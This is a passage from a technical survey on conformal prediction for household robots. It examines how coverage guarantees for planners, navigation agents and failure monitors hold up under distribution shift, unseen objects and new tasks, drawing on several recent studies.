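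Ren and colleagues tested the method on 500 questions about 267 buildings from HM3D, a collection of 3D scans of real interiors. The robot needed about 71% of the maximum number of steps to reach a success rate of 58%, compared with 85% when it stopped at a fixed relevance. Success levelled off near 60% even when the robot used all the steps, mostly because the model answered wrongly with the relevant object in view.

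Ren and colleagues split the questions at random, 300 for calibration and 200 for testing, without keeping questions about the same building together, so this was not a test on new houses. If the questions were spread evenly across buildings, more than half of the test questions were about a building that also appeared in the calibration set. The split satisfies exchangeability between questions, but treating buildings as the units would have required putting all the questions about each building in the same set.

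They also ran a real robot in six trials, two in each of three rooms that resembled homes or offices. They set the threshold in simulation, with a target of about 50% success, and the robot answered four of the six questions correctly. Six trials are too few to show whether the calibration held when the robot moved from scans to real rooms. In *CommCP*, several robots share such questions and use a similar rule for accepting an answer, but the user chooses the level directly instead of deriving it from calibration data.

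### Finding the way in buildings never seen

Navigation tests performance in new buildings more directly. In *ENCP*, Feliren, Asyhari and Saputra (2026) study agents that follow instructions such as "enter the second door" through scanned buildings. Like KnowNo, their method scores a whole route by its worst step. It first divides each step's score by 2 minus the agent's highest confidence, so that the prediction set includes more options when the agent is unsure.

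Feliren and colleagues randomly split one pool of routes into calibration and test sets 300 times, and average coverage of whole routes was within 0.2 percentage points of the target. They then calibrated on new routes in buildings from the agents' training data and tested in buildings the agents hadn't seen. Whole-route coverage was above the target in only one of six combinations of agent and dataset. The agents had probably learned the calibration buildings well enough to get lower nonconformity scores there than in unfamiliar buildings, which is the same problem as calibrating on training examples. Calibrating in buildings kept out of training would have better matched the conditions in a customer's house.

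Per-step coverage met its target in every test. For one agent with ε = 0.10, it was 96.5%, with an average of 6.7 options in the prediction set. But if each step of a six-step route were covered independently at that rate, the whole route would be covered only 81% of the time. An engineer who reports only per-step coverage could easily miss the loss of coverage in new buildings.

*CPNav* (Chen, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) calibrates a robot's search for an object, such as a chair or a toilet, without a map of the building. The robot uses two queries to a vision-language model to score each possible move, and discards moves that score below a calibrated minimum. In calibration, the program searches the routes that reach the object for the one whose lowest-scoring move scores highest, and that move's score determines the minimum. With 500 simulated searches and ε = 0.3, the robot keeps every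 move that scores at least 0.06.

The guarantee that the robot finds the object also assumes that the proposed moves include a suitable route, that the robot can backtrack to every untried move, that it moves reliably, and that it has enough steps. The proposed moves depend on the robot's history because the program removes moves into areas the robot has already explored. Closed-loop shift is therefore still possible, and the proof assumes that the right route remains available despite it.

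In HM3D buildings, the robot succeeded in 86% of 200 searches, compared with 81% without the calibrated threshold. In buildings from MP3D, a second collection of scans, it succeeded in 77% with the threshold and 68.5% without it. Even the rates without the threshold were close to or above the promised 70%, so the success rates are weak evidence of whether coverage held.

Changing the camera gives a clearer result. With the threshold unchanged, success fell from 86% to 67% when Chen and colleagues halved the camera's height to 0.45 m, and to 40% when they narrowed its field of view from 131° to 69°. Part of the drop may come from the 200-step limit, since a robot that sees less needs longer to search. Either way, a guarantee calibrated for one robot doesn't hold for a robot with a lower camera and a narrower lens, even in the same buildings.

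For the real robot, Chen and colleagues recalibrated in simulation with a matching camera and lowered the target to 55%. In 24 searches across two apartments, the robot succeeded 20 times, compared with 16 without calibration, a difference that could be due to chance. They assume the apartments fall within the calibration distribution because both are standard one-bedroom homes, and they list the assumption that simulated and real apartments are exchangeable as a limitation.

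## How much coverage can be lost when the home differs

A customer's house is almost never exactly like the calibration houses. Coverage there may fall a lot or a little, stay the same, or rise, depending on how the difference affects the nonconformity scores. Statisticians have proved limits on the loss in terms of a distance between the calibration scores and the scores in the new house.

### Four ways a house can differ

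| What differs | Household example | When coverage can stay intact |
|---|---|---|
| How often familiar things occur | The family asks for the teapot ten times as often as the calibration families did | The planner handles teapots about as well as other objects |
| Lighting and layout | The lamp is dim and the mugs hang from hooks | The detector still recognises mugs with its usual confidence |
| What words mean | "Tea" is an evening meal here, but was a drink in the calibration houses | The prediction set already contains both meanings |
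| Things never sampled | The family owns a pressure cooker, and no calibration house had one | The model happens to treat it like a familiar object |

Under covariate shift, the inputs change but the right answer to any given input doesn't, as with the dim lamp. Under label shift, some answers are right more often than before, but the inputs that go with each answer look the same, which is roughly the case with the teapot. *Not all distributional shifts are equal* (2024) separates covariate shift from a change in the right answer to the same input, which is what happens with "tea". An earlier robust method guarded against the worst combination of these two changes without distinguishing them.

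A change of meaning is hard to notice because the camera images and the instructions look normal. Whether it reduces coverage depends on how the planner spread its confidence. In the earlier example of "Bring me my mug", the planner gave the blue mug 0.50 and the white mug 0.41, and both were in the set, so coverage is the same whichever mug the family means. But if the planner gives 0.93 to making a drink whenever someone mentions tea, it will miss every time the family means the meal. Objects missing from the calibration data can also lead to wrong singletons.

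### Scores matter, not images

*Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) points out that all these differences affect coverage only through the score of the right answer. *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift* (2026) writes coverage in the new setting as the share of right-answer scores at or below the old threshold. If the threshold is 0.62 and 80% of the scenarios in a house score 0.62 or less, coverage in that house is 80%.

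A large change in the images can therefore be harmless. A customer's kitchen may have tiles unlike those in any calibration kitchen, but if the planner ignores tiles, its scores don't change. Barber and colleagues give an example with a linear model and a series of inputs in which each depends on the last. As the number of examples grows, the difference between the data and a reordered version stays above a fixed level, while the difference between their scores shrinks towards zero.

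A small change to a home can also raise a score a lot. When the family bought six white mugs with names on their bases, the score for "Bring me my mug" rose from about 0.5 to 0.83.

### Total variation distance

The total variation distance between two distributions P and Q is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same event:

d(P, Q) = max over all events A of |P(A) − Q(A)|

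The total variation distance is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. When the outcomes fall into categories, it equals half the sum of the absolute differences between the two distributions' shares in each category. The table gives invented shares for a threshold of 0.62, on the assumption that scores are spread in the same way within each band.

| Score of the right answer | Calibration | New house | Calibration, running total | New house, running total |
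|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.20 | 50% | 35% | 50% | 35% |
| 0.20 to 0.40 | 20% | 35% | 70% | 70% |
| 0.40 to 0.62 | 15% | 10% | 85% | 80% |
| Above 0.62 | 15% | 20% | 100% | 100% |

The differences are 15, 15, 5 and 5 percentage points, so the distance is 0.20. "The score is at most 0.62" is one of the events that the definition covers, so its probability can't differ by more than 0.20 between the two distributions. The same holds for any other threshold, and averaging over calibration sets gives the basic bound:

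coverage in the new house ≥ 1 − ε − d

Here the bound is 65%, while the actual coverage is 80%. The bound is pessimistic because it allows for the worst event, which in this case is a score between 0.20 and 0.40 or above 0.62. That event has little to do with coverage.

*Conformal Prediction for Early Stopping in Mixed Integer Optimization* (2026) proves this bound and a version for a single calibration set, which subtracts a further √(ln(2/δ)/(2n)). With 400 scenarios and 99% probability (δ = 0.01), this extra term is 8 percentage points. An engineer who has already applied KnowNo's Beta correction doesn't need the extra term and can say with 99% probability that coverage in the new house is at least 85% minus d.

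The new distribution can be that of a single house, so this bounds the coverage in each home, which ordinary conformal prediction doesn't do. In the example of 100 houses, each of the 15 houses where the robot always failed must be at a distance of at least 0.85 from the population as a whole. So a house can belong to the population that the engineers sampled and still be very far from the population's average.

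### A house that is partly unfamiliar

Most houses mix familiar and unfamiliar situations. Suppose that 15% of the decisions in a house fall in situations where coverage is only 40%, such as requests that involve the pressure cooker, and that the rest keep their coverage of 85%. Coverage in the house is then

0.15 × 0.40 + 0.85 × 0.85 = 0.7825, or about 78%

Coverage falls by the share of unfamiliar decisions multiplied by the coverage lost on those decisions, 0.15 × 0.45, or just under 7 percentage points. If the sets never contained the right answer in unfamiliar situations, coverage would be 72%. The mixture of familiar and unfamiliar decisions is at most 0.15 from the calibration distribution, so the basic bound gives 70%, close to that worst case.

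Coverage falls more for whole plans than for single decisions. If a plan has three steps, each with an independent 15% chance of being unfamiliar, 39% of plans contain at least one unfamiliar step. If coverage is 40% for those plans and 85% for the rest, overall coverage is about 68%.

A house can also contain only familiar situations, but in different proportions. In this invented example, coverage depends on the type of request.

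| Request | Coverage | Share in calibration | Share in family A | Share in family B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fetching drinks | 95% | 30% | 10% | 60% |
| Putting groceries away | 85% | 50% | 30% | 30% |
| Clearing the table | 70% | 20% | 60% | 10% |
| Overall coverage | | 85% | 77% | 89.5% |

*Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (2025) proves that the distance between two such mixtures is at most half the sum of the absolute differences between their shares. For family A, this is 0.40, so the bound allows coverage to fall as low as 45%. Family A's actual coverage is 77%, and no mixture of these three types could go below 70%, the coverage of the hardest type. Setting a separate threshold for each type of request, as in Vovk's method, would give every type at least 85% coverage, whatever the proportions.

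The same study tested changed proportions on a warning system for a simulated quadcopter. The system compares the current state with 25 recorded failures and should miss at most 5% of new ones. The quadcopter could start in either half of a room, and its starting half determined which pillars it tended to hit. When the recorded failures came from both halves, split 25/75 or 50/50, the miss rate stayed near 5% in all five test mixtures. When they came from only one half, the miss rate rose as starts in the other half became more common, and the theoretical bound was fairly close to the measured rate.

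The simulation covered one room with two kinds of failure, so it gives little evidence of how much coverage would be lost in a house. But it suggests that calibration visits should include some examples of every kind of situation, even if the engineers can't match how often each one occurs in customers' homes.

### When a different house raises coverage

Family B gets better coverage than the calibration families because it asks for easier things. A simulation in *Bayes with No Shame* (2026) shows the same effect for numerical predictions. The quantity to predict varied more for some inputs than for others, and most of the test inputs were ones where it varied less. Coverage rose from the target of 90% to 94.6%, but the prediction intervals extended 2.51 on either side when 2.13 would have been enough.

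For a robot that asks for help, larger sets mean more questions. The earlier threshold of 0.91 for ε = 0.05 admits any option with a confidence of at least 0.09. In a tidy house with few similar objects, a threshold of 0.62 might cover 95% of requests. If the planner gives the blue mug 0.80 and the white mug 0.12, the robot asks which one to bring at a threshold of 0.91, but would bring the blue one at 0.62.

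Barber and colleagues prove an upper limit on coverage to match the lower one. They note that, without further assumptions, nobody can predict whether coverage will rise or fall.

### Calibration examples that differ from one another

The basic bound assumes that the calibration scores are independent draws from one distribution, but engineers may combine simulated scenarios, a test apartment and a few real homes. Barber and colleagues prove a theorem that covers such mixed data, as well as data in which the examples depend on one another. Their method takes the threshold from weighted scores, as hierarchical conformal prediction does, but the engineers choose the weights. Before seeing the data, they give each calibration example a weight wᵢ between 0 and 1, with higher weights for examples that probably resemble the new house. The infinitely high score that stands in for the new example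 gets a weight of 1, and the engineers then divide all the weights by their sum.

If all the weights are 1, this is ordinary split conformal prediction. Write R for the list of all n + 1 scores, with the new example last, and Rⁱ for the same list after the new example has swapped places with calibration example i. The theorem is

coverage gap ≤ Σᵢ w̃ᵢ × d(R, Rⁱ)

where w̃ᵢ is the weight of example i after the division by the total.

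The proof swaps the new example with one picked at random in proportion to the weights. If no swap changed the distribution of the list, the new score would behave like a weighted random pick from the whole list, and it would be at or below the threshold with probability at least 1 − ε. The distances measure how much each swap changes the distribution, and coverage falls below 1 − ε by at most their weighted average. If the data are exchangeable, every distance is 0, so the weights don't reduce the guaranteed coverage.

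When the examples are independent, each term is at most 2dᵢ − dᵢ², where dᵢ is the distance between the distributions of example i and the new example. This bound is roughly twice dᵢ because a swap changes two places in the list. If the engineers have 300 simulated scenarios at a distance of 0.30 from the new house and 100 scenarios from real homes at a distance of 0.05, the terms are at most 0.51 for each simulated scenario and 0.0975 for each real one.

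| Weight on each simulated scenario | Weight on each real one | Limit on the coverage gap |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 41 points |
| 0.1 | 1 | 19 points |
| 0 | 1 | 10 points |

Leaving out the simulated scenarios gives the best limit on coverage loss, but the threshold then depends on only 100 scores and varies more from one calibration set to another. If the engineers gave every example a weight of 0, the limit would be 0, but the threshold would be infinite and the prediction sets would be useless. Barber and colleagues leave the best choice of weights to future work.

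On the Australian electricity data, reducing a data point's weight by 1% for each step back in time raised average coverage from 85.2% to 89.0%, against a target of 90%, and made the intervals about 7% wider. After shuffling made the data exchangeable, the unweighted method reached 89.9%, which confirms that changes over time had caused its loss of coverage.

The theorem's bound on lost coverage can be small even when the whole sequence is far from exchangeable. Barber and colleagues consider yes-or-no outcomes where the probability of a yes alternates between 0.51 and 0.49, as might happen if two flatmates with slightly different habits took turns giving instructions. Coverage falls by at most 4 percentage points, even though the alternation would be obvious in a long enough record.

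### The Kolmogorov–Smirnov bound

Paul and Kuchibhotla (2026), in *On a Probability Inequality for Order Statistics*, prove a tighter limit for independent scores. If the calibration scores all come from one continuous distribution and the new score from another, the coverage gap is at most the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance between the two distributions. This distance is the largest difference, over all t, between their probabilities that a score is at most t. Total variation allows for every event, but coverage depends only on events of this form.

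In the table of score bands, the running totals differ most at a score of 0.20, where they are 50% and 35%. The limits for that house are therefore:

| Method | Limit on the coverage gap |
|---|---|
| Barber and colleagues, equal weights | 36 points |
| Total variation distance | 20 points |
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance | 15 points |
| Actual gap at the threshold | 5 points |

The difference between the methods can be much larger. If the calibration software rounds scores to two decimal places and the robot's software doesn't, almost every score in the house is a value that never occurred in calibration, so the total variation distance is 1 and the basic bound is useless. But if no more than 2% of scores round to the same value, the running totals differ by at most 2 percentage points, and coverage changes by no more than that.

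Paul and Kuchibhotla use a similar example, with calibration scores at fixed, evenly spaced values between 0 and 1 and a new score that can fall anywhere in that range. The older limit approaches 2, or 200 percentage points. With a slightly higher threshold, their method has a gap of at most 3/(2n), where n is the number of calibration scores. For 400 scores, that is less than half a percentage point.

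### Does the guarantee degrade gracefully?

People sometimes take these theorems to mean that a conformal guarantee weakens gradually as conditions change. In *C-GRPO*, Fayyazi, Azizi and colleagues (2026) use conformal thresholds to decide how many answers to sample from a language model during training. They prove a version of the basic bound and say it "gracefully" connects the case with no shift to the case where coverage is uncontrolled. They then calibrated a model on GSM8K, a set of simple maths problems, with a coverage target of 88%, and tested it on other question sets.

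| Test questions | Estimated distance | Bound | Observed coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.00 | 87.5% | 87.9% |
| MATH-Algebra | 0.06 | 81.5% | 83.6% |
| MATH-500 | 0.15 | 72.5% | 76.8% |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) | 0.29 | 58.5% | 70.4% |

Coverage stayed above the bound in every test, but on the hardest questions the miss rate rose from 12% to 30%. Fayyazi and colleagues call the thresholds robust in practice, which is generous given that the miss rate more than doubled. They also estimated the distance using features such as the model's solve rate, variation in response length and overlap in wording, rather than the scores. Scores can differ more than these features do, so a bound calculated this way may not hold.

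The bound is true, but nobody knows the distance when the robot enters a house. Calculating it would take the scores of the right answers there, and an engineer who had those could calibrate in that house instead. Collecting more data elsewhere doesn't reduce the distance to this house. Paul and Kuchibhotla call the practical use of such corrections in conformal prediction "debatable" because the lost coverage disappears only if the two distributions become more alike as the data grow. If engineers can put an upper limit on the distance in advance, they can enlarge the sets to compensate, and some methods estimate the distance from unlabelled data.

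The bound on lost coverage can also be too large to be useful. The simplest form of Barber and colleagues' bound is twice the distance, so when the distance is above 0.5, the bound exceeds 1 and the guaranteed coverage is negative. They write that no method can guarantee coverage without further assumptions if the new data are nothing like the old.

Even a small distance matters when ε is small. An engineer who sets ε = 0.01 for steps that involve the microwave allows one miss in 100. A distance of 0.05 raises that to six, because the loss is added to ε and doesn't shrink with it. The bound changes smoothly with the distance between scores, but the scores themselves may change abruptly, for instance when the family buys six identical mugs.

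One defence of the bound is that it can still rank designs when nobody knows the distance. *Learning Robot Safety* uses the fact that applying the same function to two distributions can't increase the total variation distance between them. Suppose one planner's score depends only on the detector's list of objects, while another's depends on the whole photograph. The list is calculated from the photograph, so the distance between lists is never larger than the distance between photographs. The bound on lost coverage is therefore never larger for the planner that uses only the list, even in houses the engineers have never visited.

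The ranking compares only the limits on coverage loss, so a planner with a lower limit may lose more coverage in a given house. Engineers with labelled scenarios from several houses can measure the loss directly by leaving out one house at a time and calibrating on the others. They also need to compare help rates. A planner that gives every object the same confidence would rank first, because its scores are the same in every house with the same number of objects, but it would ask for help with every request.

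## Objects and tasks absent from the calibration data

Most homes contain something that no calibration scenario included, such as a hearing aid. The robot may still handle such an object correctly, because the training data for its detector and planner may have included hearing aids. But the calibration scores don't show how often the robot will mishandle such objects. In KnowNo, the outcome depends largely on how the detector describes the object, because the planner receives text rather than images.

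### A hearing aid on the counter

Suppose someone tells the robot to clear a kitchen counter where a hearing aid lies on a paper napkin. The robot should move the hearing aid somewhere safe and then throw the napkin away. The confidences below are invented, and an option again needs a confidence of at least 0.38 to enter the prediction set.

| Detector's list | Planner's highest confidences | Prediction set | Result |
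|---|---|---|---|
| napkin | napkin in the bin 0.91 | napkin in the bin | The robot throws away the napkin with the hearing aid in it |
| napkin, peanut shell | peanut shell in the compost 0.84 | peanut shell in the compost | The robot composts the hearing aid |
| napkin, unidentified small object | an option not listed here 0.41, object in the drawer 0.40 | both | The robot asks |

The prediction set depends only on the text that the planner receives. A list with a napkin and a peanut shell describes an ordinary messy counter, so nothing in the text would lead the planner to spread its confidence across several options. The detector may have had a confidence of only 0.35 in "peanut shell", but the list includes the name without the number. When an object is listed as unidentified, the text does include the uncertainty.

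When the detector omits or misnames the hearing aid, the language model writes four options about napkins, shells and bins, and the right answer is "an option not listed here". If the planner gives that option a confidence of 0.03, its score is 0.97, above the threshold of 0.62, and the prediction set contains only a wrong option. Lowering the minimum confidence to 0.03 would include the right answer, but the robot would then ask about nearly every request. The question might not help either, because someone who hears "Should I put the napkin in the bin, or do something else?" could easily say yes to the bin.

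The failure may not show up in the measured coverage. Suppose the robot mistakes a hearing aid for a peanut shell. If the people who label test scenarios read only the planner's text, they will mark "put the peanut shell in the compost" as correct and count the lost hearing aid as a success. They have to look at the real counter to catch the mistake.

### Why a low help rate is no sign of safety

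Suppose a robot meets 100 unfamiliar objects. Its detector misses 30, misnames 50 and reports 20 as unidentified. The planner acts confidently on everything except those 20, so the robot asks for help with 20% of the objects and mishandles up to 80. A worse detector that misses 60, misnames 35 and reports 5 as unidentified would lower the help rate to 5% but put 95 objects at risk.

If a robot asks fewer questions in a customer's home than it did during calibration, the home may be easier, or the robot may be missing more of what is there. Both cases produce sets with one member, so the help rate can't distinguish them. In the AmbiK experiments, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 never asked for help, yet their sets rarely contained what the person wanted. To find single-member sets that are wrong, someone has to check actions the robot took without asking.

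### What "an option not listed here" can guarantee

The fifth option gives every scenario a correct letter, so the usual guarantee applies to all five letters. Without it, no prediction set could cover a scenario in which all four of the model's options are wrong. A set containing only the fifth option counts as a singleton but gives the robot nothing to carry out, so the program must have the robot ask a question in this case too.

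The guarantee is an average over all scenarios, and the fifth option may rarely be right. Suppose it is right in 8 of 400 calibration scenarios, or 2%. At ε = 0.15, the planner may miss the right answer in 15% of scenarios, so it could miss it in all of that 2% and still meet its target. *Conformal prediction with macro-coverage guarantees* (2026) warns that, under marginal coverage, low-probability labels can be "essentially ignored".

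One remedy is to give the fifth option, "an option not listed here", its own threshold, as in Vovk's method for categories. Eight scenarios are enough for a finite threshold at ε = 0.15, but that threshold is the highest of their eight scores. If the planner gave the right answer a confidence of 0.03 in one of them, the fifth option would enter every set where its confidence is at least 0.03. This includes all three columns of the earlier bowl-and-microwave example, so the robot would ask about the plastic bowl even when the instruction named it.

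Macro-coverage is a compromise that averages the coverage of groups of answers, using weights that engineers choose regardless of how common each group is. If they weight scenarios with listed and unlisted right answers equally, a target of 85% allows 95% coverage for the listed group and 75% for the unlisted group. Coverage of the unlisted group can't fall below 70%, because coverage of the other can't exceed 100%.

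All these guarantees still require exchangeability. In the eight calibration scenarios, the model may have omitted a drawer from its list. These scenarios show how much confidence the planner gives the fifth option in such cases, but that confidence may be quite different when the missing step concerns a hearing aid. Giving some calibration examples more weight doesn't help either, because none of them contains a hearing aid.

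### Open-set conformal classification

Engineers could also calibrate the detector's labels, so that the planner receives "peanut shell or earplug" instead of a single name. But ordinary prediction sets can only contain labels from a fixed list. *Conformal Inference for Open-Set and Imbalanced Classification* (Xie, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) studies the case where new labels keep appearing.

They first prove how much coverage the ordinary method loses. Let p be the probability that the next object is of a kind absent from the labelled data. If the prediction sets contain only known kinds, coverage is at least 1 − ε − p and at most 1 − p. With ε = 0.15 and p = 0.05, coverage could be as low as 80%. In one of their examples, half of new labels are unknown after 100 observations, so a method with a 90% target covers at most 50%.

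One remedy is a "joker", a symbol that stands for every kind of object not yet seen. Like "an option not listed here", it is useful only if the program leaves it out when it isn't needed. To decide, the program tests whether the object could be new, using the kinds that appear exactly once in the data. Each of these was new when it turned up, so they show how common new kinds are and what they look like.

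Suppose the engineers have 400 labelled photographs of household objects, and 23 kinds appear only once. An old estimator by Alan Turing and I. J. Good puts the probability that the next object is of a new kind at 23/400, or about 6%. The test works as follows:

1. Train a program to rate how familiar an object looks, using only kinds that appear at least twice.
2. Count how many of the 23 single photographs look at least as familiar as the new object.
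3. Add 1 and divide by 401. The result is the p-value, which is small when the new object looks more familiar than most of the single photographs.
4. Leave the joker out if the p-value is at most a chosen level, such as 0.05.

If the new object looks more familiar than all 23, the p-value is 1/401 and the prediction set excludes the joker. If it looks less familiar than all of them, the p-value is 24/401, or about 0.06, and the set includes the joker. If a second test gives strong evidence that the object is new, the set contains only the joker. If neither test is decisive, the set contains the joker and the likely known labels.

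Xie and colleagues divide ε among three kinds of error. For ε = 0.15, the engineers could allow 0.09 for a known object whose set lacks its label, 0.05 for a new object whose set lacks the joker, and 0.01 for a known object whose set contains only the joker. The probability that any of these errors occurs is at most the sum of the three allowances, so coverage is at least 85%, counting the joker as correct for a new object.

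However, the 0.05 limits the share of all objects that are both new and without a joker, not the share of new objects that the test misses. In the example, a new object would be the 24th kind to appear once, and exchangeability makes it equally likely to have any of the 24 familiarity ranks. The program leaves the joker out when at most 19 of the others look at least as familiar, which is true for 20 of the 24 ranks, so it misses 83% of new objects. A better measure of familiarity would make the joker appear less often for known objects but wouldn't change this figure.

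Engineers who care about hearing aids should therefore make this part of the budget much smaller. At 0.01, the program leaves the joker out in only 4 of the 24 places, or 17%. But the joker then appears more often beside ordinary mugs, so a robot that asks a question whenever it sees the joker will ask more of them.

Xie and colleagues tested the method on 2,000 synthetic examples with a 90% target. As new labels became more common, the ordinary method fell below the target, but the joker method still met it. At the highest rate they tested, about a third of the test labels were new, so the ordinary method could reach at most 67%. They also tried to identify 2,000 celebrities from photographs with an 80% target. The ordinary method again fell short when there were few labelled photographs, while the joker method met the target at every sample size from 2,000 to 6,000.

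In these tests, the split of ε was chosen by cross-validation, which may invalidate the proof, although coverage held up in practice. Examples with rare labels were assigned to training instead of calibration, since a model can't learn to recognise an object missing from its training data. This assignment, with reweighting to correct for it, made the prediction sets smaller.

The method assumes that all the examples, including the new object, are exchangeable. A hearing aid must therefore be a rare draw from the same population of objects as those in the calibration photographs. This could hold if the engineers photographed objects in randomly chosen homes. If they photographed an office kitchen, the kinds that appeared once would be things like a stapler or a lost glove, and their number wouldn't indicate how many unknown objects an elderly person's home contains. Xie and colleagues leave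 distribution shift to future work. Their test also examines only objects that the detector reports, so it can catch a misnamed hearing aid but not one that the detector missed.

### A catch-all for answers that the model never wrote

When a planner generates free text instead of choosing from lettered options, the right answer may be missing from everything it writes. Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues (2025) add an "Everything Else" label for this case in *Conformal Prediction Beyond the Seen*. A prediction set that contains this label always covers the right answer, so the difficulty is using it rarely.

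One method samples several replies, groups those with the same meaning and estimates the probability that the right answer isn't among them. The estimate is the number of answers that appear exactly once, divided by the number of replies. If ten replies contain "compost" seven times and three other answers once each, the estimate is 3/10. The method uses the number of answers that appear exactly twice to judge how much another reply would reduce the estimate, and stops sampling when the reduction would be small.

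Each sampled answer scores 1 minus its estimated probability, as in KnowNo. "Everything Else" scores 2 minus the estimated probability that the right answer is missing, or 1.7 in the example. Sampled answers therefore score between 0 and 1 and "Everything Else" between 1 and 2, so it is the last option added to a prediction set. If the right answer was among the sampled answers in well over a fraction 1 − ε of the calibration examples, the threshold is below 1 and no prediction set includes "Everything Else".

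Noorani and colleagues compared their method with two earlier ones, CLM and SCOPE-Gen, which they extended with the same label. The replies came from two open language models, Llama-3-8B and Mixtral-8x7B.

| Questions | Target coverage | Coverage | Sets with "Everything Else" | Same, CLM | Same, SCOPE-Gen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric shapes | 60% | 61% | 7% | 40% | 38% |
| School maths | 95% | 95% | 16% | 70% | 61% |
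| Dates | 70% | 71% | 25% | 32% | 51% |

For a robot, a lower figure would mean fewer vague questions. The guarantee again requires exchangeability, and the estimated chance of a missing answer depends on how much the replies vary. If the detector mislabels the hearing aid as a peanut shell, all ten replies may be "put the peanut shell in the compost". No answer appears exactly once, so the estimate is 0 and "Everything Else" gets the worst possible score of 2.

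### From keys and balls to fire hydrants

Engineers can also test a planner on objects missing from its calibration data, as Wang and colleagues did when they moved CoFineLLM from an environment with keys and balls to one with fire hydrants, traffic cones and cars. The table compares the two environments at the same threshold and a 95% coverage target.

| Measure | Ordinary fine-tuning, original objects | Ordinary fine-tuning, new objects | CoFineLLM, original objects | CoFineLLM, new objects |
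|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 98.7% | 95.1% | 98.7% | 98.1% |
| Steps with help | 12.7% | 11.7% | 9.7% | 6.0% |
| Missions without any question | 41.2% | 58.9% | 49.8% | 71.7% |

CoFineLLM's 98.1% coverage with help on only 6% of steps is doubtful evidence that the guarantee carries over to new objects, because the types of mission and the available actions stayed the same. The missions were of the same four types as before (go to an object, pick it up, pick one up and go to another, or put one next to another), and the agent had the same six actions, such as turning left and picking up. The right action was always among the options, so the planner never needed a catch-all.

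The program also gave the planner each object's name and position in words, so there was no detector that could miss a hydrant or mistake it for a cone. If the text places the target one step to the left, the agent should turn left whether the target is a hydrant or a key, so the new names did not require new decisions. A hearing aid that looks like a peanut shell is harder because it calls for a different action. A test closer to that case would include an object for which the learned action is wrong, such as a hydrant bolted to the ground.

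The new worlds were probably easier as well. Both planners asked fewer questions in them and completed many more missions without asking any. The grid was smaller, so plans were probably shorter and had fewer steps at which the planner could be uncertain. Even so, coverage after ordinary fine-tuning fell by 3.6 percentage points, and it stayed at the 95% target only because it had started 3.7 points above. A planner that started at exactly 95% and lost as much would have ended near 91%.

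The sample is also small. Coverage of 98.1% corresponds to one or two misses in 80 scenarios. With two misses, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 91% to almost 100%, so the true coverage could be below the target. More scenarios from the same grid would narrow the interval, but they would still cover only one change of world, which is not enough to estimate how much coverage a planner loses when its world changes in other ways.

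Wang and colleagues write that coverage held "despite the distribution shift", which is a fair description of their measurement. But the proof behind the threshold covers only new scenarios from the calibration distribution, so it does not imply this result or guarantee a similar one in a kitchen.

### Failure monitors on unseen tasks

Many newer robots use a vision-language-action policy, a neural network that turns camera images and an instruction directly into motor commands. These policies don't plan from a detector's list of objects, so they can't miss a hearing aid because the detector left it off. But they also don't choose from a menu with a fifth option for actions not listed. *SAFE* (2025) reports that they succeed on 80–90% of tasks they have seen and 30–60% of those they haven't, and presents a monitor that can stop the robot or call a person when a task is going wrong.

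The monitor is a small network that reads the policy's internal activity at each moment and outputs a failure score. The researchers trained it on successful and failed runs of several tasks, then used conformal prediction to set a time-varying limit on the score. They calibrated the limit on successful runs only. If a new successful run is exchangeable with the calibration runs, its score stays below the limit throughout with probability at least 1 − ε.

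The guarantee therefore limits false alarms but not missed failures, so a monitor whose score never rose would satisfy it. Experiments are needed to show how well a monitor catches failures. The researchers measured this with the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen failed run scores higher than a randomly chosen successful one. A value of 50% is no better than chance. The table shows averages over four simulated set-ups, for tasks the monitor was trained on and for new tasks.

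| Monitor | AUC, seen tasks | AUC, unseen tasks |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE, simple network | 81.4% | 78.0% |
| SAFE, network with memory | 82.3% | 77.0% |
| Distance to similar past runs (cosine) | 81.3% | 73.9% |
| Distance to typical past runs (Mahalanobis) | 80.3% | 67.5% |

SAFE's performance dropped the least on unseen tasks, while the Mahalanobis method fell from 88% to 53% in one of the four set-ups. On a real robot arm with 13 tasks, three held out, no method exceeded 64% on the unseen tasks. The researchers suggest that the real tasks were more diverse and their failures had less in common.

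The conformal limit also lost its guarantee when the researchers calibrated it on seen tasks and applied it to unseen ones. The share of successful runs without an alarm stayed close to 1 − ε on two of five benchmarks and fell below it on the other three. The researchers acknowledge that scores from seen and unseen tasks may come from different distributions. They still use conformal prediction as a principled way to choose a limit, which is reasonable as long as nobody quotes ε as the false-alarm rate on a new task.

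The researchers also used the same seen-task runs to tune the monitor's settings and to calibrate the limit, so the scores may have been slightly too favourable even for seen tasks. Seven of the ten tasks in the LIBERO simulation were seen. If each task counted as one example, as each house did earlier, ε could not be below 1/8, however many runs they recorded of each task.

"Unseen" also has a narrow meaning here. In LIBERO, the policies had already been fine-tuned on the benchmark, so the held-out tasks were new mainly to the monitor. In a customer's home, the objects and the task could be new to both the policy and the monitor. The failures the monitor detected were also mostly clumsy ones, such as missed grasps, slipping objects and a frozen arm. It may miss a mistake that the robot carries out smoothly, such as dropping a hearing aid into the compost.

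### How well these policies know their own chances

A policy could also report its own confidence and ask for help when that confidence is low. Zollo and Zemel (2025), in *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models*, study whether such reports can be trusted. They call a policy calibrated if it succeeds in 80% of the trials in which it reports 80% confidence, and likewise for every other level, which is a stricter requirement than conformal coverage.

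Zollo and Zemel take the confidence from policies that output movements as tokens, for instance one token for each direction of motion and one for the gripper. The policy assigns a probability to each token it chooses, and they use the average of these probabilities before the first movement as an estimate of the chance that the whole task will succeed. Because training pushes the probabilities towards the right next movement, not towards the success of the task, they test whether the average is linked to success.

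They found that the policies were miscalibrated, overconfident in some directions of movement and underconfident in others. One remedy is to reword the instruction several times and average the resulting confidences, while still carrying out the action chosen for the original wording. This consistently reduced calibration error across models and tasks. Another remedy is to fit a separate correction curve to each direction of movement, using trials with known outcomes.

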